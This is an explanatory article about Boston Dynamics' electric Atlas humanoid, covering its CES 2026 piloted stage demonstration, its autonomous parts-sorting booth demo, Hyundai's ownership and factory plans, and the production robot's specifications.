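# Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid at CES 2026: the live demonstration, the robot and Hyundai's factory plan

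## Boston Dynamics and Atlas before 2026

On January 5, 2026, at the CES technology trade show in Las Vegas, the American robot maker Boston Dynamics and its South Korean owner, the carmaker Hyundai, showed the electric robot Atlas walking before a live public audience for the first time. An engineer steered the prototype from nearby, and the version for customers appeared only as a static blue model. WBUR's *Hyundai and Boston Dynamics unveil humanoid robot Atlas at CES* (2026) reports a plan to put the customer version to work in Hyundai's car factory near Savannah, Georgia, by 2028.

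Atlas is a humanoid, a robot with a torso, two arms and two legs that can work in spaces made for people. Three different machines have carried the name. Boston Dynamics introduced the hydraulic Atlas in 2013 and retired it in 2024. The prototype Atlas, an electric research robot, replaced it that year and is the one that walked at CES. The product Atlas is the redesigned version for sale to companies.

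### From hydraulics to electric motors

Marc Raibert founded Boston Dynamics in 1992 as a spin-off from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and for many years the company depended on defense contracts. The hydraulic Atlas came out of that work. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, funded and oversaw its development because it wanted robots for search and rescue. The agency ran a prize contest for the same purpose, the DARPA Robotics Challenge, from 2012 to 2015. Teams first competed in simulation, in June 2013. DARPA had six Atlas robots made for the best teams, which wrote the software for the live rounds of December 2013 and June 2015. Spectators had therefore seen outside teams operate a hydraulic Atlas a decade before CES, so the "first" of January 2026 applies only to the electric robot.

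The early Atlas ran on a tether, according to Carscoops' *Hyundai Now Fully Owns The Robot Maker Its Own Workers Went On*. Boston Dynamics kept developing it after the contest, and the public came to know it through online videos of parkour, backflips and dance routines. When a television crew visited in 2021, the robot could run, jump and keep its balance after a push, but it was still bulky and stiff, as CBS News' *How Boston Dynamics upgraded the Atlas robot* describes. The videos showed real feats of control, but they were edited, and WBUR notes that robot companies like the format partly because they can cut the failures. When Boston Dynamics retired the hydraulic Atlas in April 2024, though, its farewell video included many of the robot's mishaps, several with hydraulic fluid gushing out, as Drives & Controls reported.

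Those leaks partly explain the change. In a hydraulic robot, a pump pressurizes fluid, and valves send it through hoses to the joints, where it pushes the moving parts. This produces a lot of force in a small space, but it requires a pump, hoses and seals. A burst hose is a minor problem in a laboratory, but in a car plant it could foul parts and stop work. An electric robot instead has an actuator at each joint, a single unit containing a motor, gears and electronics that needs only power and a data signal. The actuator at the waist, for example, turns the torso above the hips.

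That turn of the waist is also an example of a degree of freedom, one independent way in which a robot can move. Atlas can rotate its upper body 180 degrees and walk off the way it came, while a person would have to turn their whole body around. Scott Kuindersma, the company's head of robotics research, told CBS News that no wires cross the electric robot's rotating joints, so they can keep turning. The design also removes a common fault, because wires that bend with a joint eventually break.

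Boston Dynamics promised that the electric robot would be stronger and have a broader range of movement. The range is easy to see in the demonstrations, but the claim about strength is more surprising because force was the traditional argument for hydraulics. In *An Electric New Era for Atlas*, Boston Dynamics presented the robot as a machine for "real-world applications" and said that a decade earlier it had been one of the few companies investing seriously in humanoid research. Hyundai was to be the first customer to test the robot, according to Built In's *Boston Dynamics Introduces Electric Humanoid Atlas Robot* (2024).

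Electric actuators also suit a carmaker because they are the most expensive part of Atlas, and the car industry knows how to make motor-and-gear units of this kind in bulk. They make up roughly 70% of the cost of the robot's parts, Boston Dynamics' finance chief, Amanda McMaster, said in an interview reported in *How Boston Dynamics is turning robots into a real business* (Estrada, 2026). Hyundai Mobis, the group's parts maker, will produce them at cost.

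### Who steers the robot

Whether a person is controlling a robot matters most for its value in a factory, but a video of the robot doing a job doesn't show this. In teleoperation, a person steers the robot's movements from a distance, often with a virtual reality headset. CBS News watched a Boston Dynamics scientist use such equipment to guide Atlas through stacking cups and tying a knot. If Atlas stacks the cups with nobody steering it, it is autonomous. Teleoperation and autonomy can look identical to an audience, but teleoperation requires a worker for every robot.

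Engineers also use teleoperation to teach the robot. The operator repeats a task many times, and engineers use the recordings to train a policy, a neural network that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. In the cup example, the policy would take in camera images and readings from the touch sensors in the fingers, and output commands to close the hand a little further or lift the arm. A teleoperated demonstration shows that the body can make a movement, but not whether a policy exists that can produce the movement unaided, or how often that policy would fail.

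### Three sales and a put option

Google bought Boston Dynamics in 2013. Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced a sale to the Japanese investment group SoftBank in 2017. Hyundai agreed to buy a controlling stake from SoftBank in December 2020 and completed the purchase in June 2021. According to 虎嗅网's *波士顿动力，等来救兵？* (2026), an analysis from a Chinese business site, the problem of how to make money from such advanced machines remained unsolved through all three sales. Under Google the company resembled a research laboratory. SoftBank pushed it to sell products, and Hyundai wants its robots used in a working production system.

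Hyundai bought 80% of Boston Dynamics at a valuation of about $1.1 billion. *Boston Dynamics, Google reunite on next-gen Atlas humanoid* (Crowe, 2026) gives a matching price of $880 million. SoftBank kept the rest and a put option, which gave it the right to make Hyundai buy its remaining shares if Boston Dynamics had not listed on a US stock exchange. Hyundai's later investments diluted SoftBank's holding to 9.65%. The option was due to expire on July 20, 2026.

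SoftBank exercised the option just in time. On July 16 Hyundai Motor Group announced that SoftBank had recently done so and that the group companies holding shares were reviewing how to acquire the stake under their internal procedures; 권 (2026), in *현대차그룹, 보스턴다이나믹스 완전 품는다···소프트뱅크 지분 인수*, quotes the statement. The group did not disclose a price. South Korean media estimated it at about 500 billion won (some $335 million), according to a Reuters report that Carscoops cites. The group described the purchase as still under review, although the Carscoops headline said Hyundai already owned the whole company.

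If the existing shareholders divide SoftBank's stake in proportion to their holdings, HMG Global, an investment company of Hyundai Motor, Kia and Hyundai Mobis, will own 62.5% of Boston Dynamics, and the logistics affiliate Hyundai Glovis will own 12.5%. Chung Euisun, the group's executive chair, will personally own the remaining 25%. 설 (2026), in *정의선, 보스턴다이나믹스 인수과정서 개인 지분 확대할 듯*, puts Chung's additional spending at about 120 billion won and Chung's total personal investment at around 800 billion won. Chung, who decides how many robots Hyundai's factories will take, therefore stands to gain personally if the market comes to value Boston Dynamics highly.

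Nam (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Group to take full ownership of Boston Dynamics*, reports that the price of 500 billion won for SoftBank's 9.65% stake values Boston Dynamics at a little over 5 trillion won, while securities firms have published estimates of up to 100 trillion. The terms of the 2020 option may have set the price, so the gap doesn't prove the firms wrong. But Nam notes that the market took SoftBank's decision to sell as a sign that no stock listing was close, since an owner who expected one soon would probably have kept its stake. Hyundai has said that it has decided nothing about a listing.

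### A change of leadership

Robert Playter, who joined Boston Dynamics in 1994 and became chief executive in 2019, led the company at CES. He announced his departure barely five weeks after the show. Wessling (2026), in *Boston Dynamics CEO Robert Playter steps down*, reports that he was retiring and that his last working day was February 27. Jones (2026) reported in May, in *C-suite exodus at Boston Dynamics*, that the chief operating officer and the chief strategy officer had also left. Aaron Saunders, the chief technology officer, had already left for Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, in November 2025.

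McMaster ran the company in the interim and reorganized all of it about two weeks into the job. According to Estrada, she said of the change, "We have been very slow to make it." Rohit Prasad took over on October 7, 2026, and is still chief executive in December 2026. He was previously a senior vice president at Amazon and head scientist for its Alexa voice assistant and for artificial general intelligence, according to Reuters' *Boston Dynamics appoints ex-Amazon executive Rohit Prasad as CEO* (2026). Pearl (2026), in *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout, an Ex-Amazon AI Chief Will Now*, notes that his background is in AI, not robotics, though Alexa did put AI software into a physical product. The choice fits a company that has long been good at making robots move and now has to make them useful to paying customers. It also means that most of the executives who prepared or presented the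 Atlas plan will not carry it out.

### Spot, Stretch and the losses

Boston Dynamics already sells two robots commercially, neither of them a humanoid. Spot is a four-legged machine about the size of a large dog. It walks through factories and other industrial sites, reading gauges and inspecting equipment. McMaster said it costs from about $100,000 for the basic platform to $300,000 with added instruments. The chipmaker Intel is among its largest buyers. Stretch, a single arm on a wheeled base, unloads boxes from truck trailers. Van Houten reports in *Our robotic future* that the logistics company DHL has signed up for more than 1,000 additional Stretch robots.

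In 2025 the company deployed more than 500 robots and took in around $130 million from Spot and Stretch, according to Crowe. That is respectable for the field, but 虎嗅网 reports a loss of 2.64 billion yuan for 2025 and about 8.5 billion for the five years from 2021. At roughly seven yuan to the dollar, the 2025 loss is more than $370 million, nearly three times the year's revenue. Selling a few hundred more Spots will not close that gap, which helps explain why the company now depends so heavily on Atlas.

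Unlike many younger humanoid companies, Boston Dynamics has customers who complain when a robot breaks, because it already sells Spot and Stretch. Playter made this argument to Crowe at CES, saying that the company had a team for integration, service and repair, while most rivals were giving demonstrations or selling bare platforms and hoping others would find uses for them. It was a sales pitch, but the 500 robots support it. They do not show that the experience carries over to a humanoid, which has far more joints to maintain and a much wider range of jobs to learn.

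### Why give a factory robot a human shape?

"The world is built around humans," Nik Noel, the company's vice president of marketing and communications, told Van Houten. In a car plant, the racks, aisles and handles are designed for people. A robot of roughly human size and reach could take over a workstation without a rebuild of everything around it, then move to a different one the following week. The ability to move between workstations is the more important advantage, because carmakers automated the repetitive jobs, such as welding, decades ago with arms bolted to the floor. "The work left to automate is difficult because the tasks vary so much," Playter told Crowe, and a fixed arm with its own tooling pays for itself only when the task stays the same.

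Atlas only loosely resembles a person. Playter told CBS News that robots should go beyond what people can do, and the electric Atlas has joints that move in ways human joints can't. "Human shape" in this argument means human size and reach, with two arms and two legs.

Legs are the hardest part of the humanoid design to justify. A two-legged robot has to correct its balance continuously and can fall if its power or software fails. A wheeled base stays upright with the motors off, and an arm bolted to the floor cannot fall. Legs also need actuators, which already account for most of the cost of the parts, and they drain the battery even when the robot is standing still. Car plants have flat floors, without the rubble and ladders that justified legs in a rescue robot. DHL's order for Stretch shows that a large customer will pay for wheels and one arm when the job is narrow enough. Alex Panas,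 a partner at the consultancy McKinsey who helped lead a robotics panel at CES, thought the shape should depend on the use: "In some cases, it may look more humanoid. In some cases, it may not."

Legs do have advantages indoors. A tall robot on wheels needs a wide or heavy base to avoid tipping when it lifts a load at arm's length, but a legged one can shift its feet and lean against the weight, so it can work in a narrower space. It can also step over a cable or climb a stair. Whether that is worth the extra cost depends on how cramped and varied the work is. Hyundai's first planned job for Atlas is sorting car parts into the order in which the assembly line needs them. This takes place on a level floor between racks, where a wheeled robot with two good arms would be a serious competitor. The case for legs is stronger if Atlas later moves on to assembly and has to work in and around the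 car.

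## The stage demonstration of January 5, 2026

Atlas appeared at Hyundai's media day, a press conference held one day before the show floor opened. LatestLY's *CES 2026* (2026) places the event at the Mandalay Bay Convention Center. A group of Spot robots opened it by dancing in unison to a K-pop song. Zachary Jackowski, who runs the Atlas program at Boston Dynamics, then introduced Atlas: "For the first time ever in public, please welcome Atlas to the stage."

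According to WBUR, the prototype Atlas got up from the floor and walked around for several minutes. Crowe lists the rest of the routine as a wave, a spin, a bend and another wave. Futurism's *Boston Dynamics' Unnatural New Robot Demo Will Give You Goose Bumps* describes Atlas spinning its hands at the wrists, rotating its head and then turning its whole torso around.

Accounts of the ending differ slightly. WBUR reports that the prototype swung its arms toward a static blue model to introduce the product Atlas. Crowe writes that the prototype left the stage and that the company later revealed the product from behind a curtain, although according to a photo caption in the same article, the prototype helped with the unveiling. In both accounts the product Atlas stood still, so the audience saw only the prototype move. "Now it's time to officially take Atlas out of the lab," Jackowski told the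 audience, according to RobotShop's *CES 2026 Robotics Highlight* (2026), and added that production had already started in Boston.

### What the pilot controlled

An engineer piloted the robot from nearby. Jackowski acknowledged this and said Atlas would move around on its own in real use. The press release Boston Dynamics (2026) put out that day mentions a live demonstration of the prototype but not the pilot.

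The pilot probably chose the direction and pace while the robot placed its own feet, much as a rider guides a horse. A walking robot needs this division of labor because it starts to fall very quickly. A standing robot behaves roughly like an upside-down pendulum. If its center of mass is at height *h* and a small distance *x* to one side of the point of support, gravity accelerates it further outward at (*g*/*h*)*x*, where *g* is 9.8 meters per second squared. With *h* at one meter, an offset of one centimeter grows to more than eleven centimeters within a second, which is about half the length of a foot.

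A person takes around a quarter of a second to react to something they see, which is too slow to work out the right force for dozens of joints at once. Software on the robot has to do this many times a second. It measures the tilt of the body and the position of the joints, sets the force of each actuator, and calculates where the next foot must land to stop the fall. Hyundai Motor (2026), describing a later performance, uses the term "whole-body control" for coordinating the robot's movements and balance.

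Neither WBUR nor Crowe names the interface that the pilot used. The product Atlas has an autonomous mode, a teleoperated mode and a tablet for steering, but the company did not link any of these to the stage show. The pilot could have pressed a button on a tablet to start a stored wave, or used a virtual reality headset and hand controllers to make the robot's arm copy their own.

The walk is therefore good evidence about the body and its balance software. Everyone would have seen an actuator fail or a foot land badly, and the pilot could hardly have saved the robot with a steering command. The walk is not evidence of autonomy, because a person decided where the robot went and what it did. Atlas picked nothing up, so the audience learned nothing about its grip. A few minutes on a level stage also show little about how the robot would hold up over a factory shift, when motors heat up, batteries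 run down and small errors have hours to occur.

### How far it was a first

Jackowski's "first time ever in public" is true only of the electric Atlas, since crowds had watched its hydraulic predecessor in the DARPA contest. CBS News' *Boston Dynamics' AI-powered humanoid robot is learning to work in a factory* recounts that the company had invited the television program *60 Minutes* to watch the electric Atlas learn factory work before CES. Robotics 24/7's *CES 2026* (2026) notes that a segment on the robot aired on January 4, the evening before the stage show.

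For the first time, Boston Dynamics ran the electric Atlas in front of an outside audience, at a time announced in advance and with no chance to stop and try again. The audience was mostly journalists and industry guests at a press conference. Ordinary visitors to the trade show could see Atlas the next day.

### Live shows and edited videos

Companies rarely show humanoids live because a fall can attract news coverage. In November 2025 the Russian humanoid AIdol walked onto a stage in Moscow and fell on its face, and the footage spread around the world. Until CES, Boston Dynamics guarded the Atlas prototype closely and released only edited videos of running, gymnastics and simulated factory work, according to TechRadar's *Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid robot is now a product* (2026).

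An edited video can hide many failures because the company needs only one good take. A robot that fails four times out of five has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty takes (1 − 0.8²⁰). On stage it gets a single attempt. One clean performance doesn't prove that a robot is reliable, since one that falls in one show out of ten would usually get through too. But Boston Dynamics knows from its own rehearsals how often Atlas falls, and its decision to go ahead in front of the press suggests that Atlas rarely fell, at least in this routine.

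The routine was also easy by the company's standards. Atlas walked, turned and waved, but did none of the acrobatics seen in Boston Dynamics' videos. The company has continued to film harder movements. In November 2026 it released a video of an Atlas with wheels instead of feet jumping, spinning 360 degrees in the air and landing. The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot pulls off 360-degree spinning jump on wheels* (2026) reports that the robot managed the jump on its first attempt, though viewers cannot verify this from the video. The company described the wheeled version as a research platform that it will not sell.

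A live show can mislead even without editing. At Tesla's event near Los Angeles in October 2024, the company's Optimus humanoids served drinks and chatted with guests while Tesla employees assisted them remotely. Tesla did not explain this in its presentation, and some guests found out only by asking the robots. Guests could easily credit the machines with conversation and judgment that came from people. The Atlas show carried less of this risk because Jackowski was open about the pilot, and because walking and waving look much less like independent thought than a conversation does.

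The product version of Atlas first moved in public six months after CES, according to Hyundai Motor, which sponsored the soccer World Cup. On July 5, 2026, at halftime in the match between Brazil and Norway, the robot came out of the players' tunnel at the stadium in New Jersey, imitated several famous goal celebrations and handed the ball to the referee. The Jerusalem Post's *Humanoid robot Atlas delivers match ball at World Cup* reports that engineers attached a radio to the robot's back because tens of thousands of phones in the stands ruled out ordinary Wi-Fi. Alberto Rodriguez, Boston Dynamics' director of robot behavior, said they also had to change how Atlas learned to walk, jump and run because of the grass.

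In January the engineers had avoided most of this trouble because the stage was hard and level and a pilot was close by. The stadium was a tougher test of balance, and this time the robot also carried a ball. Neither account mentions whether a person steered Atlas or started its movements, so the performance adds little evidence about the robot's autonomy.

### The booth demonstrations

The most informative demonstration at CES was at Hyundai's booth rather than on stage. From January 6, Hyundai ran a 1,836-square-meter booth in the West Hall of the Las Vegas Convention Center, according to ZUM News (2026). The Tech Lab, an area in the middle of the booth, was set up like a research laboratory. The prototype worked there, while the product Atlas was again only on display. The Asia Business Daily's *From Humanoids to Parking Robots* (2026) describes the prototype unfolding itself from the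 floor and walking, to applause, and then sorting parts from a shelf.

The sorting was a version of parts sequencing, the first job Hyundai has in mind for Atlas. The robot lifted roof moldings, the trim strips that run along the top of a car, one at a time and placed each in its assigned slot on a multilevel rack. The Investor (2026) reports that Atlas used a policy engineers had trained over several days on newly collected data, and calls this the first autonomous production task the robot had performed live in public. "This is not just a demo — it's a live experiment," said Aya Durbin, who heads Boston Dynamics' work on uses for the humanoid.

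Engineers in teleoperation gear stood next to the robot, ready to take over if it made a mistake. Durbin explained that their corrections go into the policy's training data. The Asia Business Daily called the sorting flawless, which may well be true of the part its reporter watched. For a factory, the useful figure would be the number of moldings Atlas placed per intervention, but neither The Investor nor Hyundai Motor Group (2026), in its own description of the booth, gives that figure.

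Even without the numbers, this demonstration is stronger evidence for Hyundai's plan than the stage show. The robot had to find a part, grasp it, carry it and fit it into a slot, and it chose the movements itself. But it did this with one family of parts and one rack, after days of practice on that task. A real sequencing station handles many more kinds of parts, which arrive in different containers and sometimes at the wrong angle. The booth demonstration also didn't test how Atlas would handle a part it had never seen.

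The company also showed Atlas, Spot and a small wheeled robot called MobED in seated presentations on a separate Tech Stage. Crowe reports that the week's Atlas demonstrations included both autonomous and teleoperated ones, but does not say which were which. The Tech Stage performance therefore may not have used the same software as the demonstration in which Atlas sorted moldings by itself.

### The press and the share price

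Reporters mostly liked the show. WBUR called the movement fluid and the demonstration apparently flawless, but noted that many experts think truly versatile humanoids will take a long time to reach workplaces. Crowe found the stage show low-key and thought the partnership with Google's DeepMind, announced at the same event, mattered more. Futurism was impressed and a little disturbed by the rotating joints.

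On January 9 CNET Group, which publishes CNET, PCMag and several other technology titles, named Atlas the best robot of the show (Boston Dynamics, 2026). Hyundai Motor Group (2026) lists natural movement and readiness for deployment in real manufacturing among the reasons. The judges could see the natural movement for themselves, but calling Atlas ready for deployment was generous, since the product version had not walked in public and its first factory job was two years away.

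Investors reacted far more strongly. Hyundai Motor's shares ended 2025 at about 296,500 won. They rose about 6% in early trading on January 6, as The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Up 6% on Plans to Build AI Robotics Ecosystem* (2026) reports, and as much as 14.9% the next morning. On January 21 they closed at 549,000 won, up 85% in three weeks. Hyundai was then worth about $76.4 billion, more than General Motors, according to Claims Journal's *Hyundai Motor Value Leaps Past GM’s as Atlas Fuels Robot Fever* (2026). The next day the shares reached 590,000 won, then fell on profit-taking to close at 529,000 (Financial News, 2026).

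It is hard to say how much of this was due to Atlas. The Asia Business Daily reports that people in the industry credited an 8% jump on January 19 to favorable foreign press coverage of the robot. Analysts quoted in The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor shares rally on humanoid robot prowess* (2026) pointed to the factory plan. Yoo Ji-woong of Daol Investment & Securities argued that only Hyundai and Tesla could bring humanoids into their own car plants within three years, and expected the robots to lower production costs.

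Shin Yoon-chul of Kiwoom Securities was more skeptical, saying the Atlas announcement could not fully explain the rise on January 7, partly because the product had appeared only as a static mock-up (Lee and Yang, 2026, *Hyundai Motor shares rise 15% to hit record high*). Shin thought investors were betting on a closer partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia, whose chief executive had met Hyundai's chair, Chung Euisun, at CES. Hyundai had also just hired a new head for its struggling self-driving unit and taken on Milan Kovac, who used to lead Tesla's humanoid program, as an adviser, and either move could have lifted the shares.

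The size of the rise supports Shin's doubts. An 85% gain to $76.4 billion added roughly $35 billion to Hyundai Motor's market value in three weeks. In July, the reported price of SoftBank's stake valued Boston Dynamics at about a tenth of that gain, and Hyundai Motor owns only part of the company. Even if the terms of the option kept that price low, most of the January gain must have come from hopes for what Hyundai would do with robots in its factories, or from news that had little to do with Atlas.

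## The production robot: design and specifications

The product Atlas is taller than the prototype that walked at CES, weighs about the same and has different hands. Nearly all its published figures come from its seller, Boston Dynamics. The company's sales sheet, *Embodied Manufacturing Intelligence* (2025), dated December 23, lists them but names no outside laboratory that checked them. No customer had the product robot at that date, so the figures describe what engineers designed it to do rather than how it performed over long use in a factory.

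The prototype's figures are less certain. The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors* lists the prototype at 1.75 meters and 90 kilograms. The robot directory Humanoid Guide lists 1.5 meters and 89 kilograms in an entry marked "not verified". The last hydraulic Atlas had almost exactly those measurements, so the directory probably reused the older machine's figures. The prototype's 50 degrees of freedom and running time in the table below come from the same directory entry.

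| | Prototype Atlas | Product Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Height | about 1.75 m | 1.9 m |
| Weight | about 90 kg | 90 kg |
| Degrees of freedom | 50 (unverified) | 56 |
| Each hand | three digits, 7 degrees of freedom | four digits, 13 degrees of freedom (October 2026 version) |
| Running time | 3 hours (unverified) | 4 hours, or 2 with heavy lifting |
| Purpose | research and demonstrations | sale to factories and warehouses |

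The production Atlas weighs 90 kilograms. Enlarging the prototype equally in every direction would have increased its weight with the cube of its height, to about 115 kilograms, so engineers must have made the product slimmer or lighter inside.

Boston Dynamics' *Atlas Evolution From Research Robot to Industrial Humanoid* confirms that the company is already manufacturing the product version. According to *Tesla's Humanoid Rival Has Arrived* (김, 2026), a spokesperson said in February that performance testing of the research version would end as the product went into operation.

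### Three fingers or four

Reports differ on the number of fingers, partly because some writers count the thumb and others don't. In Boston Dynamics' *Ask a Roboticist*, Karl Price, a mechanical engineer who worked on the prototype's gripper, says it has three fingers, one of them an opposable thumb. At CES, Crowe saw "a new four-fingered hand" on the product, while RoboHorizon's *Boston Dynamics' Atlas Got New Hands and We Have So Many Questions* (2026) called the same hand three-fingered. These two counts agree if RoboHorizon left out the thumb.

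Boston Dynamics presented the current hand in October 2026. Фокин (2026), in *Робот Atlas остался без мизинца*, summarizes the company's description of the hand, which has four digits. The thumb has four degrees of freedom and each of the three fingers has three, for a total of 13.

That number also helps explain the total of 56. Two hands of 13 leave 30 degrees of freedom for the rest of the body, about what a humanoid needs for six joints in each leg, seven in each arm and a few in the waist and neck. Subtracting the prototype's seven per hand from its total leaves 36. If both totals include the hands, the product gained degrees of freedom only in its hands, and the rest of the body became simpler. Boston Dynamics would also have had the 13-joint hand in mind when it wrote the sales sheet in December. But the company has not broken the total down, and the prototype's figure is unverified.

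The prototype's gripper was deliberately simple. An earlier version had tended to fail in long use, according to Popular Science's *Robot hands are becoming more human*, so the engineers built a rugged successor with seven actuators, touch sensors in the fingertips and cameras in the palm. Its fingers could bend 90 degrees inward or backward. Scott Kuindersma showed CBS News that one digit could swing around to oppose another for small objects, or the hand could open very wide for large ones. Price argued for stopping at three fingers because a factory hand has to lift heavy parts and survive a knock against a table, or even the robot falling on it, and a hand with fewer fingers has fewer things that can break.

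If each actuator has a 0.1% chance of failing during a shift, a robot with two seven-actuator hands has about a 1.4% chance of a hand failure in that shift, and a robot with two 13-actuator hands has about a 2.6% chance. The new 13-actuator hand therefore needs better actuators than the old one to be equally reliable.

The fourth digit lets Atlas use tools made for people. A robot can hold a power drill steady with three digits, but it has none free for the trigger. With four, Фокин reports, it can hold a drill or a welding torch and press the button at the same time, turn an object within the hand, and catch one that starts to slip. Europa Press' *Boston Dynamics muestra la nueva mano de su robot humanoide Atlas* (2026) adds grinders to the list. These abilities matter much more for assembling cars than for sorting roof parts, which the prototype already managed with the old gripper.

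Boston Dynamics left out the little finger after an experiment on its own staff. Employees strapped their little fingers to their ring fingers for a day and noted what they could no longer do. The team decided that the benefit of a fifth digit did not justify three more actuators in each hand. The test was rough, since people compensate for a missing finger with skills that Atlas lacks, but it was an easy way to find out which jobs need the little finger.

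Alberto Rodriguez told IEEE Spectrum that "hands are a ruthless design trade-off" and that many current designs sacrifice reliability and ease of manufacture, in an interview quoted in *How Atlas' Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control* (Lee, 2026). Some robot hands keep their motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with cables, which makes the fingers slim, but the cables stretch and wear. Boston Dynamics put the actuators in the finger joints as replaceable modules, so a technician can change one without rebuilding the hand. The resulting hand is slightly larger than an average human hand.

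The company has not shown how long the new hand lasts. By October it had run only its first experiments in moving trained policies from simulation to the real hand. It had not announced whether it would fit the hand to robots it had already built.

### Reach, strength and sealing

Boston Dynamics lists Atlas's reach as 2.3 meters. This must be how high its hands can reach above the floor, since an arm that long would be longer than the robot is tall. A person of about 1.8 meters can touch the same height without standing on tiptoe. Atlas can therefore use the top shelf of a rack built for people, but it has no great advantage in reach over a tall worker.

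Atlas's strength is more unusual. It is rated to lift 50 kilograms briefly, 30 kilograms repeatedly and 20 kilograms with one hand. The US workplace safety institute NIOSH recommends that a person lift no more than 23 kilograms, even under ideal conditions. A plant should not have a person lift 30-kilogram parts all day without a hoist, but Atlas could do that job if the 30-kilogram figure holds.

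Atlas can lift 50 kilograms once but only 30 kilograms repeatedly over a shift, mostly because its motors heat up. An electric motor needs more current to produce more force, and the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current. Leaving aside the weight of the arms, a 50-kilogram load therefore produces about 2.8 times as much heat as a 30-kilogram one.

How much the robot can lift also depends on how far from its body it holds the load. Holding 20 kilograms 30 centimeters in front of the shoulder requires about 59 newton-meters of torque, or turning force, from the shoulder actuator. At 70 centimeters, it requires about 137. The sales sheet lists weights without distances, so a plant would need to test the robot with its own parts and racks before relying on those weights.

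Two demonstrations in 2026 came close to these limits. Miller's *Boston Dynamics' Atlas Robot Redefines Robotics with Autonomous Heavy Lifting* (2026) reports that in June Atlas lifted and carried a loaded mini-fridge of more than 100 pounds (45 kilograms), although engineers had trained it mainly on objects of 50 to 70 pounds. In a documentary released on September 30, Atlas pulls a wheel and tire from a car with both arms. The Korea Daily's *Atlas Humanoid Robot* (2026) describes the scene, which was filmed at the Robotics Metaplant Application Center (RMAC) in Georgia, where Hyundai trains and tests Atlas. A car wheel with its tire often weighs 20 to 30 kilograms, so this is the kind of load the robot would face at work. But Boston Dynamics and Hyundai co-produced the film, and neither demonstration shows how many such lifts Atlas can make in a row.

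The robot is rated IP67, a standard code for sealing. The 6 means that no dust gets in, and the 7 means that the device survives half an hour under up to a meter of water. Boston Dynamics tells customers that they can spray Atlas or wipe it down, which would help in a plant with oil, metal dust and coolant. Strictly, IP67 doesn't cover spraying. Resistance to water jets is tested separately and shown by a 5 or 6 as the second digit, and a device that passes the immersion test doesn't automatically pass the jet tests. A customer who wants to clean Atlas with a strong hose would need a jet test result. Sealing also makes cooling harder, because fresh air can't flow over the motors and their heat has to escape through the housing.

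Atlas can work between -20 and 40°C. That includes open loading docks in winter and many frozen-food warehouses, which run at around -18°C. It also includes a Georgia warehouse on a hot summer day, but not the area around a paint oven. Batteries deliver less energy in the cold, but Boston Dynamics has not given a separate running time for low temperatures.

For parts sequencing, Atlas also has to identify which part comes next. It can use a barcode scanner and read radio tags, and the company's Orbit software connects it to the factory system that tracks the order of cars on the line. The sales sheet doesn't list walking speed or the number of parts handled per hour. These figures would matter more to a plant manager than the maximum lift, because if a robot handles half as many parts per hour as a person, the plant needs two robots to match that person's output, however strong they are.

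### How much of the day Atlas can work

Boston Dynamics promises four hours of battery life in normal use and two with heavy lifting. When the battery runs low, Atlas walks to a station, swaps it in three minutes and returns to work. At those figures, the robot is available for 240 of every 243 minutes (98.8%) in normal use and 120 of every 123 minutes (97.6%) with heavy lifting.

By comparison, a robot that had to stand still during the 1.5-hour charge would be available for only 240 minutes out of every 330.

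| | Normal use | Heavy lifting |
|---|---|---|
| Work per battery | 240 min | 120 min |
| Available with a 3-minute exchange | 98.8% | 97.6% |
| Available if it had to wait for a charge | 72.7% | 57.1% |
| Exchanges in 24 hours | about 6 | about 12 |
| Robots per charger, on average | 2.7 | 1.4 |

The last row is calculated from how often a robot needs a fresh battery and how quickly a charger can supply one. In normal use, a robot needs one every 243 minutes and a charger finishes one every 90 minutes, so each charger can support 243/90 = 2.7 robots. One charger is therefore enough for two robots, and three are enough for eight. With heavy lifting, a robot needs a fresh battery every 123 minutes, which lowers the ratio to 123/90 = 1.37, so one charger supports one robot and three support four.

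This assumes that a charger fills one battery pack at a time, that a full charge takes no more than 1.5 hours and that the robots take turns. Two robots sharing a charger need at least three packs, and the station needs an empty slot where Atlas can put down the old pack before it picks up the new one.

The three minutes probably don't include the walk to and from the charging station. If Atlas needs two minutes each way, its availability falls to 97.2% in normal use and 94.5% with heavy lifting. A plant could avoid most of that loss by putting stations near the racks. This is fairly easy because the charger can run on 110 volts, the voltage of an ordinary American wall socket, or on 220.

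These percentages exclude faults, repairs and the pauses Atlas makes when a person comes near. One 20-minute stoppage would take up 4.2% of an eight-hour shift, more than three times as much as all the battery exchanges in normal use. Whether Atlas can achieve the "continuous" operation the company promises therefore depends much more on how often it drops a part, gets stuck or breaks down than on battery exchanges. Boston Dynamics has not published figures for any of these problems.

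Atlas's design allows it to change its own battery. The battery sits on the outside of the robot, within its reach, and cameras in its movable head let it see parts of its own body, as Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Hyundai reshapes vehicle production at Metaplant America* explains. The company advertised the feature in January. In August, Electronics For You's *Humanoid Robot Swaps Batteries Autonomously to Cut Downtime* reported that Atlas could now detect a depleted battery, change it in under three minutes and resume its task without help.

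### Joints, spare parts and repairs

The production robot keeps the prototype's most striking feature, joints that can rotate endlessly because no wires cross them. Such joints usually carry electricity and data through a slip ring, in which a contact on one side slides along a metal ring on the other. Kuindersma did not tell CBS News whether Atlas uses slip rings or another method.

Endless rotation saves time because a joint without stops can always take the shorter way to its next position. An ordinary robot joint stops just short of a full turn, so if the next position lies a little past the stop, the joint has to travel almost all the way back around. At a rack, Atlas can also take a part from one side, turn at the waist and place it on the other side without moving its feet. If this saves three seconds in a 30-second task, the robot handles about 11% more parts per hour.

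Other changes make the robot easier to build. Boston Dynamics says that this generation has far fewer unique parts and that car-industry suppliers can make every component. A robot can have dozens of joints but only a few types of actuator if engineers use the same type in several places. The factory then makes each type in larger numbers, which lowers the price, and a customer can keep a few spares that fit many joints. Rodriguez gave the same reasons for the redesign in an interview with Koetsier, in *Boston Dynamics*. However, a shared actuator must be strong enough for the most demanding joint, so it is heavier than necessary in the others. A design fault would also affect every joint that uses it.

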